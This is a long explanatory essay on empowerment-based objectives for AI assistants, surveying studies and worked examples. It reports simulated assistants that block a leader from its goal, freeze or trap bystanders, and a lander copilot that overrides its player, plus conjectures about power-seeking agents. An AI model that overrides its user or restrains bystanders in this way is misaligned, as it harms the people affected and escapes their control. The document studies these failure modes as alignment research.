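The theorem depends on this symmetry and concerns perfectly optimal agents in finite environments. It also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. But an altruist helps one particular leader, whose goal may lie in the smaller branch.

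More choice also brings diminishing returns. Going from four final states to eight adds one bit to the logarithm of the count, but raises the expected reward only from 0.80 to 0.89. Too many options can overwhelm people who make mistakes, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that avoids this. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a study of people working with AI support, suggests that once users have some choice, adding more may not make them feel more autonomous. It warns that designers could exploit this by offering choices with little practical effect.

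Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that people often confuse: that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve many different goals, and that agents will therefore pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. The altruist needs only the weaker claim, that options are useful, so Thorstad's criticism of the stronger one hardly affects it.

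The bank robbery, however, raises a different problem for choice. If the altruist leaves the vault open, the leader can reach more states, so the discrete count goes up even if the leader would almost never take the money. Some of the options that make a person powerful are options to harm or control others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they don't yet understand formally when or why this happens.

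### Conditioning on the altruist's actions

In a shared world, the state includes both the altruist and the leader, so an altruist that maximised plain entropy could raise its score by making its own state more varied. Suppose the leader is locked in a cell. The altruist can either wander among four squares, which adds 2 bits of entropy to the joint state, or stand on a switch that opens the cell and gives the leader two places to go, which adds 1 bit. It would score higher by wandering and leaving the leader locked up.

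Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition on the altruist's actions over the same period, A_alt:

H(S | A_alt) = H(S, A_alt) − H(A_alt)

Wandering adds no uncertainty once the altruist's actions are known, so the altruist scores 0 bits for wandering and 1 bit for standing on the switch.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) deliberately includes both agents' variety in the objective. Its agent shares a space with a pet that moves at random, and the agent can open or close a fence by pressing a lever. When the variety of its actions and the variety of states had equal weight, the agent left the fence open almost all the time. It gave up some variety in its own actions because the pet's movements added more to the total. With different weights it would balance the two differently, since the objective doesn't prioritise the pet's freedom.

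Restricting the sensor to the leader's state would stop the altruist from scoring for its own wandering, but it would not make conditioning unnecessary. An altruist could still toss a coin and carry the leader left or right accordingly. The leader's position would then have 1 bit of entropy, all of it due to the altruist. Conditioning removes that bit, because

H(S_L | A_alt) = H(S_L) − I(S_L; A_alt)

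The last term is the altruist's own effective influence on the leader's state, so the conditioned score is the leader's variety minus the part the altruist controls.

### Ben's choices

Suppose Ben is the leader. If Ana is the altruist, the paper's formula conditions on her command m. If an assistant is helping Ben and Ana is a third person, the formula conditions only on what the assistant does. In that case the table conditions on Ana's command, which is an extension for this example and not part of Franzmeyer and colleagues' method.

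| Case | Sides the box can reach | H(X) | H(X given m) | H(b given m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obedience | 2 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Override | 2 | 1 | 0.286 | 1 |

Without conditioning, neither the count nor the entropy shows obedience or override. Ana gives each command half the time, so the box is equally likely to end up on either side in all three cases. An assistant that used the paper's formula to help Ben would not detect a problem if Ana took over the box completely.

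Conditioning on the command lowers the entropy of the box's position by 0.531 bits under obedience and 0.714 under override, the same amounts that the command adds to Ana's empowerment. The entropy of Ben's action, shown in the last column, falls only under obedience. This reduction equals Ana's influence reward, so if she earns 0.531 bits for affecting Ben's choice, his immediate choice conditioned on the command is 0.531 bits lower. An agent trained to maximise Ben's choice would therefore have a reason to undo the influence that Ana's reward encourages.

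The two measures differ if Ana always gives the same order. If she says "left" every day and Ben complies nine times in ten, she earns no influence reward, but his choice is still only 0.469 bits. He would get the same score if nobody gave him orders and he went left nine times in ten because he liked it. The score shows how little his behaviour varies, but not whether the reason is Ana or his own taste. Good advice can also lower it. If Ana tells him which side of the room is dry and he usually listens, his conditioned choice falls just as it does when he obeys an order.

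Even the 0.286 bits under override overstate Ben's choice. His own decision accounts for only 0.052 bits, and the other 0.234 come from chance, since nobody can predict on which days Ana's command will fail. A less reliable override mechanism would increase this uncertainty, and all of it would count as his choice.

### Doors and dead ends

Franzmeyer and colleagues began with a small grid of open areas and narrow passages. When the leader moved at random, all three measures were higher in open cells and lowest in a dead end. They then trained a leader to fetch an apple, froze its policy, and trained an altruist to maximise the leader's choice. The altruist looked 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead, with a discount factor, which sets the weight given to future choice, of 0.1 or 0.7. They compared this method with assistance via empowerment, an earlier method that rewards a helper for raising a person's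 empowerment.

In the door version, the apple lay behind a door that stayed open only while the altruist stood on a switch. With a long look-ahead and a high discount factor, the altruist went to the switch and stayed there, and the leader got the apple. With a short look-ahead and a low discount factor, the altruist did nothing useful.

In the dead-end version, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of the low-choice corridor, so the leader could reach it without help. With a high discount factor, the altruist stayed out of the way if its look-ahead was long. If its look-ahead was short, it stood at the entrance to the corridor and blocked the leader from the apple, the leader's only goal. The leader would have had few moves available inside the corridor, so keeping it out preserved its choice.

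A longer look-ahead fixes this because the leader can walk into the corridor and out again. From a distance, the corridor's cells are extra places to go, and blocking the entrance removes them. But this only works if the leader can come back. Suppose Ben can move freely among four rooms, and a fifth room has a door that locks behind him for good. With the fifth room open he has five places to go, or 2.32 bits; with it shut he has four, or 2 bits. If he would go in at the next step, leaving it open earns the altruist 2.32 bits once and nothing afterwards, while shutting it earns 2 bits at every step, or 6.67 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.7. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because Ben has no further choices once he enters the fifth room. People make such commitments deliberately, for example when they take vows or sell a house, and a helper that keeps their options open against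 their will is controlling them.

### Foraging and tag

In the second experiment, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The leader had learned to forage with a partner that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues then replaced the partner with an altruist whose only reward was the leader's immediate choice. The leader collected about as many apples as it did with a partner trained on the foraging reward, and far more than with a partner that moved at random.

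The altruist never received the leader's reward, but it did receive information that depended on that reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice directly from the policy of the leader, which had been trained with apples as its reward. The altruist could therefore learn something about the leader's goal from how undecided the leader was at each moment. A helper that had to estimate a person's policy from observation would have less information.

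The third experiment was a game of tag in a continuous space. Pursuers earned reward for touching the leader, and altruists earned reward for the leader's immediate choice. The altruists learned to intercept the pursuers and protected the leader better than agents trained directly to prevent tags. One likely reason is that the leader's choice gives a signal at every step, while tags happen only occasionally.

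Protecting the leader may not always raise the entropy of its next action. A leader with a pursuer on one side has a clear reason to run the other way, so its behaviour varies less than when it is safe. But a leader that is surrounded may find every direction equally bad and move at random, so the entropy of its next action would be high even though it could not escape.

### Protection and domination

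In tag, the altruists help the leader by physically restraining the pursuers, whose choices carry no weight in the objective. Most people would call this protection, because the pursuers are trying to catch the leader, the leader is doing nothing to them, and an altruist who blocks them mainly takes away their ability to catch someone.

The altruists' reward includes none of these facts. They would get the same reward for trapping a passer-by whose presence made the leader's movements less varied. Yang and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulated assistants, some of which repeatedly froze a harmless bystander who came near the user. If the pursuers were guards trying to stop a thief, the same reward would also train the altruists to obstruct the guards.

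In the lamp-and-box example, suppose Ana is overriding Ben, and an assistant wants to increase Ben's choice over the lamp and the box, given what Ana does. The assistant could disable her override, shut her away from her lamp so that the lamp stays as it is, or take the lamp from her and give it to Ben, who switches it on half the time.

| What the assistant does | Ben's choice | Ana's empowerment |
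|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.286 | 1.714 |
| Disables Ana's override | 1 | 1 |
| Also shuts her away from the lamp | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the lamp to Ben instead | 2 | 0 |

Disabling the override takes 0.714 bits of empowerment from Ana, all of which she had by reducing Ben's. Locking her up as well takes another bit from her and gives Ben nothing, but the assistant's score stays the same, so it has no reason to prefer the milder restraint. The assistant scores highest in the last outcome, where Ben has everything. If its sensor covered only the box, it would lose the incentive to bring about that outcome, but it would still be indifferent between disabling the override and locking Ana up.

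A restraint looks like protection if it removes only the restrained person's control over someone else, lasts no longer than the threat, and uses no more force than necessary. Checking this requires scoring both the restrained person and the protected one. It also requires a view about who was entitled to what beforehand, which can't be derived from either score.

### Several beneficiaries

Franzmeyer and colleagues briefly consider a case in which two agents share a resource, but their main experiments have one leader. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) develops objectives for an agent that has its own task and affects several people. The paper draws on their 2022 work.

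One version rewards the agent for the options that others still have when it finishes. An option here is a skill or task, such as cooking a meal, together with the set of states in which someone can start it. If s′ is the final state, the agent's last reward is

α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ P(I) · 1[s′ is in I]

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the sets I of states in which each option can start, with each set weighted by how likely someone is to try that option. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent gives up for others. If all options are equally likely, the bonus is proportional to the number that can still be started. But someone who can start a task may not be able to finish it. Under override, Ben can always start pushing the box to the left, so the bonus still counts that option even if he can't complete it.

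Another version uses other people's expected rewards, with a separate weight for each person. In its main example, an agent, Alice and Bob all need to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest way runs through Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. If the agent gives Alice no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes round. With a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, which loses it 50 points, and Bob then has to take the longer way too.

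The fence restrains Bob to protect Alice, as the altruists in tag restrained the pursuers. Unlike in tag, the calculation counts Bob's extra steps, with the same weight as the agent's own. Whether Alice gets the fence still depends on the weights the designer chooses.

Alamdari and colleagues also describe rules that give priority to the person who is worst off, or that penalise losses without rewarding gains. The next table applies such rules to the assistant's four courses of action, using the bits from the previous table in place of expected rewards. The last column counts each person's score only up to its level before the assistant acted.

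| What the assistant does | Sum | Worse-off person | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.286 | 2 |
| Disables Ana's override | 2 | 1 | 1.286 |
| Also shuts her away from the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.286 |
| Gives the lamp to Ben instead | 2 | 0 | 0.286 |

The sum rules out the needless restraint but is equal for the other three. Ben gains every bit that Ana loses over the box, and the same goes for the lamp. Counting only losses protects Ana's lamp, but it also protects her control over Ben, because it uses the situation under override as the baseline and so counts the end of that control as a loss to her.

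Only the rule for the worse-off person selects the outcome in which Ana keeps her lamp and Ben gets his box back, and it does so because that outcome happens to be equal. If Ana had ten lamps and had never interfered with Ben, the same rule would favour taking several from her and giving them to him.

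## Raising one person's empowerment at a bystander's expense

Most assistants trained to raise human empowerment serve one person, the user. Anyone else in the same environment is a bystander. The usual objective has no term for bystanders, so they affect it only through the user's empowerment. A bystander may get in the user's way, be something the user controls, or not appear in the calculation at all.

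### Counting where the user could end up

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to help people without knowing what they wanted. The title stands for "assistance via empowerment", the method with which Franzmeyer and colleagues later compared their own. Other assistants try to infer the user's goal, and a wrong guess can leave the user worse off. Du and colleagues instead add the user's estimated empowerment to an ordinary reward:

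R = R_original + c · E_user

R_original covers things that matter whatever the user's goal is, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. In the paper's first illustration, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to go through, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more destinations than opening the right two.

Du and colleagues then simulated a person who heads straight for a goal but starts with heavy blocks around her. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. To score a position, the program samples 1,000 possible futures, counts the different final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count. The table shows the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid.

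| Assistant | Person reaches goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, one correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |

The goal-inference assistant failed when it moved a block onto the person's true goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about where she wanted to go. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took longer to help.

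The grid had no second person, but suppose we add Ben, who wanders among four cells while Ana cannot move. If the count covered Ben's position as well as Ana's, there would be four final arrangements, or 2 bits, even though Ana would control none of them. If the count covered only Ana's position, Ben would matter only as an obstacle, and the assistant could raise her score by moving him out of the way, just as it moves a block.

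In a continuous space, counting doesn't work because almost every final state is different. The variance proxy in the last row of the table instead measures how widely the final states spread out. It is quick enough to compute while a person is playing, but it can rank situations differently from empowerment. Someone who can reliably reach either 0 or 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment and, if she picks at random, a variance of 25. Someone who can reliably reach any whole number from 0 to 10 has 3.46 bits but a variance of only 10. The proxy also includes spread that the user didn't cause, so a bystander who kept shoving the user could raise it.

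#### A copilot for a lander

Twenty people tested the proxy in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A copilot that couldn't see the site could change their controls. It earned a reward for successful landings and a bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over 10 random futures. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the bonus.

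Participants also rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot made the lander steadier but left them with less control over the side thrusters. Player and copilot steer the same lander, so the variance measures how far the lander could go but not who decides where it goes. When Du and colleagues set the weight c too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

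### Estimating the influence the user actually has

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced random futures with the user's actual behaviour. Their objective is effective empowerment, added up over time:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(A_t; S⁺ | s_t)

Here A_t is the user's action at step t, γ is the discount factor, and S⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. The assistant must observe the user's actions but doesn't need a model of the user's goals.

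To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train two predictors by contrastive learning. Each learns to pick out the future that really followed from a set of unrelated ones. Both know the current state and the assistant's action, but only one knows the user's action. The difference between their scores for the true future estimates, up to a constant,

log [ p(s⁺ | s, a_assistant, a_user) / p(s⁺ | s, a_assistant) ]

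The assistant earns this difference as its reward. If the user's action makes the future much easier to identify, the action must have mattered.

In the lamp-and-box example, suppose Ana says "left" to an obedient Ben and the box goes left. Her command raised the probability of that outcome from 0.5 to 0.9, so this part of the assistant's reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.848 bits. If Ben disobeys, this part is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.322 bits. The average is 0.531 bits, the part of Ana's empowerment that comes from Ben's obedience. The calculation would be the same if the command went to a motor that failed one time in ten.

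#### Results in a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated user imitated human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
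| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, although another pot was nearly full. Filling that pot first would have finished a dish sooner, but following the user's lead made the user's choice of pot matter more.

Myers and colleagues also relate effective empowerment to how well the user does. If J is the user's expected reward, averaged over possible goals, and β measures how reliably the user prefers better actions, then

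√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is about 2.718. A high E therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the possible goals spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the calculation looks far enough ahead. It doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help with the goal a particular user has. It also doesn't constrain what happens to a bystander, because J contains only the user's reward.

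#### Who counts as the human

The state in this method is the joint state of the user and the assistant. If the state also included Ben, Ana's influence on what he does would add to her score.

Myers and colleagues assume a single human, but note that their formula can also be read as empowering every agent other than the assistant, or adapted to target one individual. The first reading would treat Ana and Ben as one person with one combined action. Their combined effective empowerment is 2 bits whether Ben is independent or obedient, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

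For the second reading, Myers and colleagues warn designers to consider whose empowerment they maximise, because power has historically been unequal. They add that someone could reverse the sign and use the method against political opponents.

### Leaving the important decisions to the user

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code. The state is the program text so far, and the user's action is the next token, one of the short pieces of text that language models read and write. At each turn, the assistant suggests a continuation, which the user accepts or rejects before writing more.

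The user's effective empowerment is the information that the next token gives about the later text. It can't exceed the entropy of that token:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If a token is easy to predict, the user gains little influence by typing it, and the assistant might as well type it instead. Ellis and colleagues use a language model to estimate how predictable the text is. Their training programs are attempts at programming-contest problems, written by another language model that stands in for a human programmer. For each training example, they take one of these programs, cut it at a random point, and find the longest continuation that satisfies

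−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η

The assistant learns to suggest that continuation and then stop. In the simulations, η was 0.32, so the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.8. Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.857, and all four have 0.343, so the assistant stops after three and leaves the fourth to the user.

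The inequality is more reliable for choosing what to write than for recognising what matters, because low entropy guarantees low empowerment but high entropy doesn't guarantee high empowerment. For example, the wording of a comment in a program may be hard to predict and still have almost no effect on the code that follows.

#### The study with programmers

Eighteen people worked on a programming problem with two assistants built on the same small language model. One used the new method, and the other was the untrained model with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

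| Measure | Empowerment method | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). A smaller majority, 61%, found the suggestions more relevant, but this result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work.

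Another possible explanation is that they liked having fewer interruptions. The empowerment assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, and judging from the figures, each person accepted about 17 of them, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. In the study, η was 4, so the assistant could go well beyond completing the obvious and suggest text to which the model gave a probability of just over 6%. In simulations, however, the method also beat versions of the assistant trained to give short suggestions of fixed or random length, so brevity is unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

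#### What the program text leaves out

The model includes only one person, so its state leaves out the colleagues who will maintain the program and the people who will use it. If Ana and Ben edited the same file, the model could represent Ben only through his text, and Ana's score would include her influence on what he wrote next.

Ellis and colleagues discuss the risk that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, and consider their own method free of that risk because it is designed for collaboration. Their reasoning doesn't address the power an assistant could give its user over other people.

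The methods differ mainly in what they count as an outcome.

| Method | Outcome in the user's score | How a second person could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in a grid | Final positions of the user and the blocks | As an obstacle, or as another thing whose position varies |
| Variance proxy | Final position of the lander | As a cause of extra variation |
| Contrastive estimate | A later state of the whole environment | As part of what the user influences |
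| Predictable text | Later text of the program | Through what they write |

### When people want fewer options

A person may reasonably choose something that lowers their empowerment. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to far fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from having children. In an online discussion of whether empowering people would be enough to make AI safe, Zhao adds the examples of tourists who take a submarine into the deep ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Zhao concludes that human empowerment is not safe to maximise, citing the copilot that hovered instead of landing.

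One reply is that the copilot didn't look far enough ahead. If the lander had limited fuel and the player's life went on after the landing, hovering until the fuel ran out would destroy every later option, so a copilot that looked further ahead would land. On this view, many apparent losses of empowerment are also exchanges. Tourists in a submarine give up some money and a few hours of freedom, but come back with knowledge and a story to tell.

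The reply works for the lander but not in general. Zhao points out that an assistant with a longer look-ahead may never let the user spend any money. And an assistant that counts only options has no reason to favor a permanent commitment, however far ahead it looks, as in the example of the door that locks behind Ben.

A more modest reply is that an assistant doesn't have to maximise only empowerment. Du and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 in the lander experiment and suggest combining it with goal inference. Ellis and colleagues' assistant can only make suggestions, which the user can reject. The objection is therefore much weaker against using empowerment as one part of an objective than against treating it as a complete account of what people want.

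A fall in a bystander's empowerment is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove harm. For example, someone who agrees to hold a ladder steady has fewer options while doing so, and nobody has wronged them.

### When helping the user disempowers someone else

A robot that helps a nurse shares the ward with patients and other staff. Yang and colleagues study such situations with one assistant, one user and one bystander. By their definition, the assistant disempowers the bystander if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Given a reference assistant for comparison, the two conditions are

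E_user(assistant) > E_user(reference)

E_bystander(assistant) < E_bystander(reference)

The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend harm, or the user to gain because the bystander loses. An assistant that opened a door for the user and carelessly shut another on the bystander would meet both of the definition's conditions.

#### Tradeoff actions

A tradeoff action raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Yang and colleagues found that their assistants often chose such actions, even when another action would have helped both people. They leave the exact conditions for disempowerment to future work, but the basic reasoning applies in any environment. An ideal assistant takes whichever action gives the user the highest total score over time. If some tradeoff action gives the user a strictly higher total than every action that spares the bystander, the assistant will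 choose a tradeoff action, because the bystander's loss has no weight in its objective. The bystander is then worse off overall unless the assistant's actions at other times make up for the loss.

The size of the bystander's loss does not affect the assistant's choice. If one action gives the user 2 bits and takes 1 bit from the bystander, and another gives the user 1.9 bits and takes nothing, the assistant will choose the first to gain the user an extra 0.1 bits.

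The argument fails if the assistant never reaches such a state, for example because the room is so open that nobody can block anyone. It also fails if a harmless action is just as good for the user, because the assistant then has no reason to prefer either action and may still harm the bystander. The bystander's loss may also be temporary. An assistant that pushes a box in front of the bystander and soon pulls it back may do little damage over the whole period.

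### Boxes, corridors and freezing

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of small simulated worlds with walls and boxes, to test when assistants disempower bystanders. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. They don't compete, since both can stand on the same goal at once, but they can't walk through each other or move the boxes.

The two simulated people first learn to reach their goals while the assistant acts at random. Their policies then stay fixed while the assistant learns to raise the user's score. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal.

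Yang and colleagues estimate the user's empowerment as how much information a sequence of the user's actions gives about the user's own later state, assuming that the user acts at random. This estimate therefore doesn't count control over a box or the bystander. Any harm to the bystander is a side effect of giving the user more room, much as the stronger pendulum constrained the weaker one while keeping itself upright.

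#### Four ways to harm the bystander

An earlier version of the paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, describes the assistant's behaviour in four hand-designed grids. In the first, the assistant could push and pull boxes next to it. It freed the user from a corner by pushing a box to one side, which shut the bystander in a corridor. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it did neither.

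In the second grid, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, so some of its mistakes were permanent. The restriction made it less useful to the user, while the bystander lost about as much as before. Limiting what an assistant can do may therefore reduce the help it gives more than the harm it causes.

The assistant in the third grid had no body and could move any box from a distance. It could no longer block a corridor by standing in it, but it still disempowered the bystander by moving boxes. In the fourth grid, it could also freeze the bystander in place for four steps. It did this more and more during training, and the user's empowerment rose as the bystander's fell.

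Whether freezing someone helps the user depends on where that person is. Suppose Ana is in a corridor and chooses at random between stepping left, staying and stepping right. With nobody nearby, her action gives 1.585 bits of information about where she ends up. If Ben is in the cell to her left half the time, it gives 1.126 bits. Freezing him raises this to 1.585 bits if he is frozen somewhere else, but lowers it to 0.918 bits if he is frozen in that cell. If he is too far away to reach her, freezing him changes nothing.

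The assistant disempowered the bystander in all four grids with each of four objectives: estimated empowerment, the variance proxy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice and entropic choice. Replacing mutual information with a simpler count of options therefore did not protect the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also made 110 variations of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including cases where the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor and the assistant could not block it with the box. Because the variations all had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, they show that the result doesn't depend on the goals, but not how common it is in other rooms.

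### Adding the bystander's score

An obvious remedy is to give the assistant the sum of both people's scores:

E_user + E_bystander

Yang and colleagues call this sum joint empowerment, but van der Heiden and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, which treats the group as a single agent. Yang and colleagues tested the sum on the 106 variations in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander.

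With the summed objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the others. The bystander also earned more reward than with the original assistant. But the user earned significantly less, because the assistant no longer helped the user in some ways that would have harmed the bystander. In the original grid, both people still did better than with an assistant acting at random.

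The paper's appendix reports the split slightly differently, with gains in 51 layouts and continued disempowerment in 55. Where the bystander gained, their empowerment was only about 2% higher than with a random assistant, and in the other layouts it was only about 0.6% lower. Using the sum therefore mostly prevented harm to the bystander and seldom helped them much.

The way Yang and colleagues chose the layouts probably also produced some of the improvement. They kept only those in which the first assistant had produced poor results for the bystander, and a second assistant would probably do better in some of them by chance. The consistent gain over the original assistant is harder to explain this way.

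Whether the user's loss counts against the summed objective depends on what the user was entitled to. Yang and colleagues see the loss as a weakness of the objective, because the assistant's job is to help the user. But if the user had gained that reward by trapping someone in a corridor, a good assistant may have to give it up. The sum can't be used to decide this, because a bit of empowerment counts the same no matter who holds it or how they got it. The sum also becomes harder to use as the number of people grows, since the assistant must know what every bystander can do.

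### Fixed people and random baselines

The simulated people follow fixed policies, so a bystander who finds the corridor blocked can't work out a new strategy, ask for help or complain. Real people could do all three, which might reduce the measured harm. But they might also learn to avoid a robot that had once shut them in, and so lose some of their freedom even if the robot never blocked them again.

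The results also depend on using a random policy as the reference. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes trap people and sometimes free them. The behaviour being evaluated might count as more or less harmful if the reference were instead an assistant that does nothing.

Empowerment estimates that assume random behaviour have a different weakness, which is that they measure whether a bystander could take an exit but not whether they would. Blocking a corridor that the bystander never uses lowers their score as much as blocking the only way to their goal. Yang and colleagues partly make up for this by also reporting rewards, which depend on what each person is trying to do.

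Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the detailed examples to contain a bottleneck, and that disempowerment doesn't occur in every space. Their experiments show that an assistant can harm a bystander without malice and without any conflict between the two people's goals, but they can't be used to estimate how often a robot in a real home or hospital would do so.

### Ana as the user and Ben as the bystander

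Suppose an assistant serves Ana and can leave Ben alone (independence), persuade him to obey her (obedience), or install a mechanism that lets her command move the box whatever he does (override). If it maximises her empowerment over the whole state, it prefers override (1.714 bits), then obedience (1.531 bits), then independence (1 bit).

The next table compares obedience and override with independence. The last column measures Ben's effective empowerment over the box once Ana's command is known.

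| Case | Ana's gain | Ben's loss | Ben's loss, given the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Override | 0.714 | 0.993 | 0.948 |

Yang and colleagues' definition correctly classifies override as disempowerment. Installing the override mechanism is a tradeoff action because Ana gains empowerment and Ben loses almost all of his. Persuading Ben to obey does not meet the definition, because his measured loss is 0, even though Ana then largely determines what he does. It would meet the definition only if Ben's score were calculated with Ana's command taken as given.

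Adding Ben's score to the objective would make the assistant give up override. But the plain sum of the scores is highest when Ben obeys, so the assistant would try to make him obey.

The program behind the grid experiments would rank the cases differently. It counts only the user's own state in those experiments. If it likewise counted only Ana's lamp here, the assistant would have no preference among the three cases. If it counted the whole state but assumed that Ben acts at random, Ana would score 1 bit under both independence and obedience, and 1.714 bits under override. The assistant would have no reason to make Ben obedient, but it would still have a reason to override him.

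Because of the same assumption, Ben's own score doesn't show that he obeys Ana. If he acts at random, he ignores what she says, so his score is 1 bit even when the calculation takes her command as given. Detecting the 0.531 bits he loses by obeying requires both the command and a model of how he really responds to it.

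## Objectives that protect the people under someone else's control

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham designed an objective that, unlike a plain sum of empowerment, gives a bit of empowerment more weight when it belongs to someone with little power. They proposed a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised one from explicit axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The objective is meant for an AI system that deals with many people and doesn't know what any of them wants. It has no term for one person's power over another, so it protects someone under another's control only if being controlled lowers that person's own score.

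### Counting the goals a person could attain

A goal in this framework is a set of states that a person might want, such as all states in which the lamp is on. For each possible goal g, the robot calculates the person's capability C(g), which is 1 if the goal is already attained and otherwise the expected capability at the next step multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C(g) is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal if she had it, discounted for delay.

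The calculation needs a behaviour model that covers every goal a person might have. To find Ana's capability for a goal, the robot assumes that she pursues it and averages everybody else's behaviour over all of their possible goals. Her individual power is then

I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ, which must be above 1, sets how strongly the measure favours reliable outcomes. Suppose ζ is 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, can attain any one of the four outcomes with probability 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has log₂(1) = 0 bits.

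Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of requirements. Relabeling the goals must not change the score, and a comparison of two states must not depend on goals that are equally attainable in both. Together with continuity, these requirements imply that the score is a function of a sum with one term per goal. An unattainable goal must add nothing. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score, so each term must grow more than proportionally with C. Multiplying every capability by the same factor must not change the ranking of two states, so each term must be a power of C. Finally, if a person takes part in two unrelated situations at once, her total power must be the sum of her power in each, so the function applied to the sum must be a logarithm. The requirements constrain C itself less, and the two researchers chose the simplest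 formula for it that met them.

They suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits, and one who can't influence which of k equally likely outcomes occurs has −log₂ k. But someone who can't influence an outcome that is certain anyway has 0 bits, so unpredictability lowers the score even when the person has no control either way. Suppose Ben always puts the box where Ana says, so he decides nothing. He has 0 bits over the box if she says "left" every day, and −1 if her orders are random.

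### Why the last choice counts most

The robot combines the individual scores into the group's present power:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h)

Each person h contributes a term that shrinks as that person's power grows, and P rises as the sum of these terms falls. The parameter ξ sets how strongly inequality lowers P. At ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so P is 0. If one has both bits and the other has none, the terms are 0.25 and 1, and P falls to −0.32 even though their combined power is still 2 bits.

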